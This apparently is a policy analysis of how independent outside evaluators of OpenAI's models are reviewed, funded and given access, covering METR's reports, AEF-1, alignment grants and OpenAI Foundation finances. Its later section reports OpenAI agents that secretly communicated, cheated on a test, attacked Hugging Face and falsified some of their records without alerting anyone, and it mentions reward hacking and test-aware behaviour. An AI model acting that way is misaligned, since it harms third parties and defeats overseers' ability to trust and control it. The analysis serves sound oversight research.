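METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report would check for confidential information and not judge the report's conclusions about risk. METR says it made no changes to the report's conclusions, takeaways or tone, and no other changes it considered problematic. It could also freely publish the parts that depended only on information that had since become public, as under the Researcher wording.

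METR said OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Communications staff were also involved, which is odd for a review meant to protect secrets, since their job is usually to protect a company's reputation. However, they may only have been coordinating the announcement.

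Neither OpenAI's account of its contracts nor METR's note records a case in which OpenAI refused publication or forced an evaluator to change a conclusion. METR published complaints about the short time it had with o3 and about the undisclosed thresholds for gpt-oss, so some criticism reaches the public. But the public might not learn of a refusal, because an evaluator could need OpenAI's permission to reveal it. An evaluator that expected OpenAI to object might also soften its draft before OpenAI saw it.

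According to METR's account of its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements. Any of the companies could still have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its non-public information. They could also redact that information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims without a notice to readers.

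METR acknowledged that its dependence on strong working relationships with companies affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR admitted that its relationships with the companies had influenced its choices, and the admission is credible because METR had little to gain from it. Companies can therefore influence a report they have no right to approve, because the evaluator will want access again. METR stands by its conclusions, however, and leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal editing.

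### Cash, credits and tokens

OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, including direct payment, API credits and other subsidies for using its models. It argues that the field needs stable funding. It also promises that no payment depends on an assessment's results, though an evaluator could still lose the next contract.

METR avoids that risk by taking no money from AI companies. It says it relies on donations and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but it accepts free tokens from AI companies, which it describes as "significant". AVERI similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but takes API credits from six companies, including OpenAI.

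Transluce is also unpaid for its 2026 pilot, but it is unclear whether Apollo accepts OpenAI's offer of pay. One of Apollo's concerns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is that poorly resourced evaluators may achieve little.

An evaluator can't pay salaries with free tokens, but having more of them can change its results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cybersecurity test by AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator limited to the smaller budget would have underestimated the danger. METR could in principle use donations to pay for tokens, but only the developer can give it early access to an unreleased model.

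### OpenAI's guidance on evaluation reports

The playbook, which OpenAI published in May 2026, recommends what evaluators should disclose about their methods. A report should state the claim it tests, such as whether a model has an ability or a safeguard can resist an attack. It should also describe the tasks, the version tested, the tools and budget, and the methods used to get the best performance. Evaluators should check whether the model cheated, refused tasks, had seen the answers before or deliberately did badly.

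These details can change how readers interpret a result. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours by excluding successes that came from reward hacking. In a test by Apollo, GPT-5.5 answered correctly even though high scores might have led developers to block its deployment. But in 52 percent of the samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, which makes its good behaviour less reassuring.

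In the invented case, an evaluator following the playbook would report how it set up the 100 trials and whether the model suspected a test. OpenAI's recommendations do not cover reporting who paid, who approved the text or what the company removed. Even reporting on methods is subject to "security or confidentiality concerns", and the contract determines much of what is confidential. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, the subject of the invented finding. Following the playbook would make a published report much easier to judge, but it would not give the evaluator any additional right to publish.

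### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has tried to set terms for the relationship between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which released a standard and checklist called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. Among other conditions, the company under evaluation must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt the standard.

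In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman points out that someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's early 2026 report, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this.

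The standard also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. For instance, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but readers would want to know whether Anthropic still holds its stake.

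Better disclosure could fix these problems. Bak-Coleman's objection that AEF-1 cannot deal with the incentive of future access is harder to answer, because even an evaluator with nothing to disclose may hope to be invited back. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a contract meets the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to real evaluation projects but had to judge independence from visible signs because the contract terms were not public.

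In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, and funding that makes them confident they would survive publishing an unflattering report. Companies could redact material only through a time-limited process and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Under these terms, the evaluator in the invented case could have published the 30 deletions before the launch, perhaps without the technical details.

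Several signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from such terms, though that does not make the terms unreasonable. A larger problem is that both the standard and the letter are voluntary. An evaluator can refuse a contract that falls short, but it then loses access, and OpenAI can look for a less demanding evaluator.

### The Illinois law and who chooses the auditor

From January 1, 2028, outside audits will no longer be optional for OpenAI. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, applies to frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to MINT Lab, these developers must commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a high-level summary.

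The law leaves other decisions to the developer, which still commissions the auditor. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company is following the rules that apply to it, and so might never run the test in the invented case. Even if the auditor ran it, a high-level summary might not mention the 30 deletions. The law guarantees some outside scrutiny, but less open-ended research in which an evaluator chooses the question.

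Several proposals would also change how evaluators get work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies either evaluate their own models or select the vendors who do. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* instead proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into, and describes philanthropic money as too unpredictable and too small to support the field. Brundage has also suggested pooled funding, along with a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

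Brundage's rule addresses evaluators' fear of losing the next contract more directly than a ban on company money does. If another body assigned evaluators, OpenAI could pay for the work but could not punish a harsh report by hiring someone else. The evaluators' independence would still depend greatly on who ran that body. Tech Policy Press's plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, convene the fund's founding members and provide its initial funding.

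*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to reduce the risk that one becomes too close to a company over repeated engagements. An evaluator with a fixed end date would have less reason to please the company. But its successor would have to learn OpenAI's systems from the beginning, a serious drawback when evaluators often get only two or three weeks with a model.

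## Alignment research money given through other bodies, 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, to The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that Britain's AISI had launched the previous summer. OpenAI had run the Fast Grants itself, from the call for proposals to the choice of winners. This time a government body did that work, and OpenAI added its money when the process was nearly over. The arrangement was close to Brundage's suggestion that companies pay their auditors but not choose them.

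OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. OpenAI wanted outsiders to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working as models improved. A company that has built its products on those methods has less reason to look for such ideas itself.

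### How The Alignment Project chose its grantees

The fund began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its early backers included Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Canada's AI Safety Institute and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several private funders joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI's contribution was about a fifth of that total and nearly half of the new money.

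AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. Sixty projects, fewer than 8 percent of the applications, won funding. They are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

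Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. Recipients may also get computing time and advice from AISI's alignment researchers.

OpenAI said its money did not influence the selection process, and the timing makes this credible. The call for proposals came out months before OpenAI joined, and the British government announced OpenAI's contribution and the 60 awards together.

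UK AISI lists seven expert advisers who guide the fund's direction and research focus. One of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, also chairs the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee. Another, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded a nonprofit that won a grant. Nothing suggests that either of them intervened in a decision, and such overlaps are inevitable in a small field. But AISI's announcement does not name the reviewers or the moderation board's members, so outsiders can't check who stepped aside from which decision.

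The case that OpenAI's money funded extra research is also stronger here than it was for the Fast Grants. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the fund would have had £21.4 million, enough for about 48 projects of average size, so OpenAI's money may have paid for about 12 more. Some of those 12 might have found support elsewhere, and another backer might have provided the money instead. But the proposals had passed expert review and were waiting for money, whereas the Princeton team with a Fast Grant already had five other sources of support.

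OpenAI had reason to expect the fund to last longer. In February both AISI and the British government said that a second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. So far the fund has held only one round, as the Fast Grants apparently did.

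### Two of the sixty projects

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system tracks where information on the web came from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model learns to tell fact from opinion. Another part divides reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should judge claims without pursuing aims of its own and would therefore have less reason to deceive anyone.

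OpenAI sells agents that act on a user's behalf for hours at a time. Through the fund, it is also helping to pay for a LawZero project whose designers regard agency as a source of danger. OpenAI might have chosen LawZero without the fund, but a company picking projects alone could easily have preferred work closer to its own plans.

At Stanford University, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying how training settles on one solution when many are possible. In its simplest form, the usual method repeats a small adjustment:

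new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the error

The weights are the numbers inside the model, and the slope shows which changes to them would increase its errors. Each step therefore moves the model downhill, towards fewer errors, until it settles at a low point. A large model has many low points. Two versions that do equally well in training may behave differently on new inputs, and researchers can't readily predict which version the method will produce.

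Silverstein had already developed an alternative with G. Bruno De Luca, called Energy Conserving Descent. It treats the weights like a ball that rolls without losing energy to friction, so the ball does not get stuck in the first hollow it reaches, and physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape. The Stanford team will test the method at a meaningful scale and wants to find out whether people can use this predictability to control training, for example by steering it away from simple solutions that are misaligned.

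AISI described both projects when it awarded the grants, so it could report only plans. Any results published by December 2026 would be early. Energy Conserving Descent predates the grant, so any later paper would need to show what the new money added.

A third grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember and what it should forget. All three projects are very different from the work OpenAI usually commissions, and none sets out to examine OpenAI's models or decisions.

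### What the OpenAI Foundation has pledged and awarded

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 created a much larger source of money. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a large stake in the commercial company. The Foundation has announced both long-term pledges and grants to named recipients, but only some of the money is for safety.

| When announced | Purpose | Amount | Status |
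|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2025 | Health research and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledge with no timetable |
| December 2025, with a second wave in 2026 | Community organisations | $50 million | Awarded |
| March 2026 | All programmes, over the next year | At least $1 billion | Pledge |
| April 2026 | Life sciences and curing diseases | $100 million | Announced as grants |
| Mid-2026 | AI resilience | More than $130 million | Grants not yet final |
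| October 2026 | Community organisations | $50 million | Awarded |

The grants presumably count towards the pledges, so adding these amounts together would count some money twice. When the Associated Press (2025) reported the $25 billion commitment, the Foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. The later pledge (Fortune, 2026) has a deadline, but it covers jobs, health and community programmes as well as resilience.

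The clearest awards are for community work, not safety research. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports a first wave of $40.5 million for 208 community groups, followed by another $9.5 million. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), a further 163 organisations will share $50 million for purposes such as local journalism, the arts and help with housing. Recipients may spend the grants as they like and need not use OpenAI's products.

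"AI resilience" is the Foundation's term for society's ability to cope with the risks of AI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the programme. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, securing critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. Zaremba still considers alignment critical but now sees it as one part of a larger problem.

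Only the work on model safety clearly includes alignment research. Zaremba wants that work to support advances in alignment science, independent institutions that evaluate models, and public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy models safely. He did not name any recipients or say how the $130 million would be divided among the four areas. An equal split would give each about $32 million, more than four times OpenAI's gift to The Alignment Project.

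Zaremba promised to share the grants publicly "soon". On October 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation home page still directed readers interested in AI resilience to the same essay. The Foundation may well have signed grants by then and paid some of them. Until it publishes a list with amounts, the $130 million is best treated as money it intended to award, because outsiders can't tell how much has reached alignment researchers.

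### A fortune in OpenAI shares

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, worked out what the Foundation's shares might be worth. In October 2025 it held 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. The following March the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which included the new money. If the Foundation still held 26 percent, its stake would be worth about $221 billion. If the company issued new shares for the entire $122 billion, everyone else's share would shrink:

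26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 ≈ 22.3%

That would leave the Foundation with about $190 billion. Even on this lower estimate, it gained roughly $60 billion in five months, and it could lose money just as fast. A 1 percent fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation $1.9 billion, nearly twice what it pledged to spend in a year.

This gives a funder of safety research an awkward incentive. If the Foundation paid for a study showing that a profitable OpenAI product is unsafe, the study might serve the Foundation's mission but could also reduce the money available for everything else the Foundation supports, including further studies. The Foundation's directors are legally bound to its mission, and a diversified endowment would make that duty easier to follow.

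The problem extends beyond OpenAI's own foundation. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Stan points to Redwood Research, one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

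Donors who have sold their shares no longer have a reason to protect the share price, so Stan's point is strongest for people and institutions that still hold them. The OpenAI Foundation is the most extreme case, since nearly all its known wealth is a stake in one company.

### The campaign's assessment

Staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the assessment that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026. They found some progress in the Foundation's philanthropy. They thought its chosen subjects fit its mission and considered Zaremba and Jacob Trefethen, the head of its life sciences programme, promising appointments.

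The assessment also argued that the Foundation was moving too slowly. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. The $1 billion it planned to spend in a year was less than 1 percent of its wealth, while American law requires a private foundation to spend about 5 percent. The assessment called this especially odd because Sam Altman had recently predicted that OpenAI would have artificial general intelligence internally by the end of the year. If the people in charge believe that, they should expect money for safety to be worth much more now than in ten years.

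The criticism is fair, though 5 percent would be a lot for a new organisation to give away. Five percent of $190 billion is $9.5 billion, roughly what the Gates Foundation spends in a year. A handful of new staff could not give away that much carefully, and the Foundation might have to sell shares in an unlisted company to raise the money. But it could quickly have given a few hundred million dollars to funds that had already reviewed their applicants, as OpenAI did on a small scale in February.

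Another complaint is that the Foundation may be paying for things the company would otherwise fund. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies, while OpenAI's contribution came from the Foundation. Similarly, if the Foundation started paying safety evaluators whom the company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's safety spending could rise without any more evaluation being done.

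OpenAI has not clearly replied to these criticisms. The assessment had also criticized the Foundation because nearly all its directors sat on the company's board too. On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, as a director whose only role at the company is as a non-voting observer. This met one of the campaign's demands but wasn't necessarily a response to it, because OpenAI had already agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to make such an appointment by late October.

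### A fund that returned to its funders

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to support independent research on their products. The four companies and several philanthropic donors contributed more than $10 million, and a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed it. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members were the same four companies, took over management of the fund.

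According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, 11 recipients selected from over 100 proposals shared more than $5 million. The fund had issued the calls for proposals in late 2024, while Meridian still ran it. Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI, and the University of Toronto is studying how groups of AI agents punish bad behaviour. Apollo Research and SecureBio, which both test OpenAI's models before release, also won grants. These grants are not payments from OpenAI for those tests, but they mean that an evaluator can depend on AI companies more than its contracts alone would show.

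The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent obstacles. That may be a sensible use of a small balance, but it leaves less room for research questions the Forum's members have not thought of.

OpenAI used an outside organisation differently for its Safety Fellowship, which began in September 2026. Fellows can work in Berkeley at Constellation, a research centre that also handles questions about applications. OpenAI reviews the applications itself, so the choice of fellows isn't independent of the company. Its staff also mentor the fellows, which may be worth some loss of independence for a newcomer. Fellows receive a monthly stipend and API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI expects each to produce substantial work, such as a paper or dataset, by February 2027.

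### Whether the influence goes away

Most research on how company money affects science comes from medicine and public health. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had no industry sponsorship. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how companies influence the choice of research questions. Companies tended to favour research on things they could sell, and some industries had used grants to draw whole fields towards subjects that suited their legal and political positions.

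These findings don't fully apply to alignment. A theorem about training methods usually can't come out for or against a sponsor's product the way a drug trial can, so sponsorship has less opportunity to bias the answer. The risk of bias is greater when a company funds tests of its own models. The evidence on whether funding affects which questions researchers study seems more relevant to The Alignment Project. In AI, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla showed in 2021 that large technology companies had funded many computer science professors at leading universities, but they did not measure how the money changed the research.

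Air pollution research offers an encouraging precedent for funding research through an intermediary. The US government and the motor industry have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute since 1980. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that largely confirmed a link between fine particles in the air and earlier death, a finding unwelcome to carmakers. The tobacco industry also had a research council with scientific advisers, but Lisa Bero and colleagues found in 1995, from internal company documents, that lawyers chose some of the projects outside the advisers' review, which let the industry direct money despite the intermediary.

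The Alignment Project looks more like the pollution institute. OpenAI provided a fifth of the money, and one of its main competitors was already a backer. OpenAI joined too late to write the call for proposals, and grantees don't have to please it to finish their projects. The intermediary seems to have removed nearly all of OpenAI's influence over which projects were chosen.

OpenAI still decided which fund to support. It chose one devoted to alignment, where outsiders mostly develop theory and methods, and in its reasoning it left research that depends on frontier models largely to the companies. Anyone investigating whether OpenAI had released a model too early would probably need a different funder, and would certainly need information that the grant does not provide. AISI also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since it tests the company's models under a voluntary agreement.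 That could make AISI hesitate over a proposal to investigate the company, though it need not affect a grant for mathematics.

OpenAI's $7.5 million was for the current round only, so OpenAI can also decide whether to give again. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid offending any of the fund's backers, even when no backer has asked for anything. A commitment to fund several rounds in advance would reduce that pressure.

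## Outside assessors inside OpenAI, July to December 2026

While a mathematician with a grant from The Alignment Project can work without access to OpenAI's internal records, outsiders needed that access to find out why the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the evidence was on OpenAI's own computers, and they could read it only with the company's permission.

Early that month, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because an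 estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. They worked together to find a way to cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

The agents could already produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they attacked another company for information. They did not need it, because OpenAI had not included that check. They knew the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely held them back, and Wijk and colleagues found no attempt by the agents to alert a person.

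In an early account, The Decoder had reported a simpler motive, stealing test solutions. It also reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. Hugging Face could reconstruct much of the attack from its own records, which showed about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, but finding out why the agents attacked required reading their chains of thought.

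### Six days on the premises

OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked under a contract with METR. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) identifies Greenblatt as chief scientist of Redwood Research. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice in August. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 in free API credits, mostly to have AI models read the evidence.

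The extra visits mattered because the first evidence was incomplete. OpenAI initially supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this collection, the investigators took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found the agent for only three. OpenAI estimated from a larger check that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

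For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. The investigators already had some of them. This time they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the collection, and they estimated they now had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. They also learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though every case they found was a small experiment.

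OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back, which it did not have to do. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the report would have relied on OpenAI's own selection, which left out most of the relevant activity. The team would have disclosed this limitation but could not have corrected it.

### What OpenAI left out of the inquiry

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, though the answer could have helped OpenAI by shifting some of the blame to ExploitGym. The inquiry found that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

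Three other questions were excluded: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Those answers would be the most useful for preventing another attack. Axios reported that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable, which makes the agents' training at least as important as the weakness they exploited.

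OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure continued after July 13. The investigators could examine neither, nor could they assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent a repeat.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators could read what these agents had written but could not run the model to test, for example, whether it would behave the same way when given a solvable task. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

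The other 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the team then used to analyse most of the evidence. Three people could not have read more than a thousand transcripts themselves in six days, as many were millions of tokens long. The model produced well over a thousand pages, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and made errors the team did not notice for some time. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

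### Redactions and goodwill

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the inquiry's scope and terms, which both sides had agreed at the outset that the team could describe. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, and the team paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions marked in the text. This is much more useful than an unexplained gap, because readers know that people who saw the missing material thought the argument held without it.

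OpenAI commented on more than confidential information, and in response Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had reported no change of tone after OpenAI reviewed its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. The investigators published their report on August 26, at the same time as OpenAI released its own account, which they had not seen or checked.

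Critics objected that OpenAI could have withdrawn its cooperation at any point, and that METR's and Redwood's chances of investigating the next incident depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues largely conceded the point about incentives but stood by their conclusions. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected their judgement while they drafted it and negotiated redactions.

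The published report is not flattering to OpenAI, so METR's reliance on the company's goodwill did not produce a whitewash. But goodwill is a weak basis for an inquiry into an attack on another company. When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand the airline's records even if the airline disliked the board's last report. METR could ask for more data and explain in public what it had lacked, but OpenAI decided whether to provide it.

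### Promises in September

The attack made outside access a public issue. Anthropic said it would bring in independent evaluators with access like that of its employees, and on September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). "Employee-like access" is vague, since employees' access varies by job, but it suggests that an evaluator could investigate a question across the company without negotiating for access at each step.

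On September 22 OpenAI published its own conditions, which consisted of four areas for assessment and seven principles for assessors to follow (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Such delays make sense for security flaws, as in OpenAI's bug bounties. They are harder to justify for a finding about something OpenAI has already done, such as training a model in a way that encouraged deception, because publishing it would not help anyone repeat the harm.

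Apollo Research welcomed the companies' commitments at the end of the month but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked the necessary access or if their findings had little influence on real decisions. Apollo had an interest in the outcome because it had already taken steps to become an embedded evaluator.

On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), OpenAI and five other companies have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A company could meet those deadlines without giving anyone employee-like access, so on access the accord falls short of what Altman had promised.

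### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October, news came out that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

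In the statement NPR quoted in November, OpenAI defended the evaluation programme and gave no reason for the dismissals. Korbak's role and the timing don't establish that OpenAI punished someone for being too helpful to outsiders.

The dismissals could still affect evaluators, whatever the reason for them. The investigators had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and described them as forthcoming. Employees who have since seen the company dismiss the evaluators' main technical contact may say less or decide not to talk at all. Assessors would have trouble telling when an employee who agreed to an interview was holding back.

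Later in October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several weaknesses in how OpenAI had monitored its own agents up to July, and OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### The four agreements

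OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on November 16. The four organisations have different subjects and terms, and "embedded" refers to quite different jobs.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
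| Staff | Six people | Interpretability researchers | Number unclear | Number unclear; OpenAI must approve each person |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Pay | Unclear | Unclear | None, under METR's standing policy | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Models' internal workings | Checkpoints, records of training and testing, and monitoring records for the chosen run | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
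| Employee interviews | Employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Works with OpenAI's researchers; interview terms unclear | Unclear | Not among its published terms |
| Redaction and publication | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | May publish after OpenAI redacts confidential material | One public report; OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models must stay out |

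Apollo Research has the largest known team, with six people working for four months. That is roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators in the summer. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

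This design makes failure visible. If Apollo only looked for bad behaviour and found none, readers would not know how hard it had looked. To assess a claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", Apollo has to ask what records would prove it and whether OpenAI keeps them. The claim about training may be the hardest to support. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo showed that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour whatever the grader seems to reward over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership.

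METR's assessment examines how misbehaviour arises in training, one of the questions OpenAI had excluded in the summer. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR will set its own priorities within it and can follow a lead from one experiment to the next. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Of the four arrangements, this comes closest to independent research on a subject that nobody could study from outside OpenAI.

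According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its staff may spot a problem inside a model during training before it does anything visibly wrong. That could be very useful, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The comparison is fair, because an engineer who helps debug a training run is not well placed to tell the public afterwards whether the run was safe.

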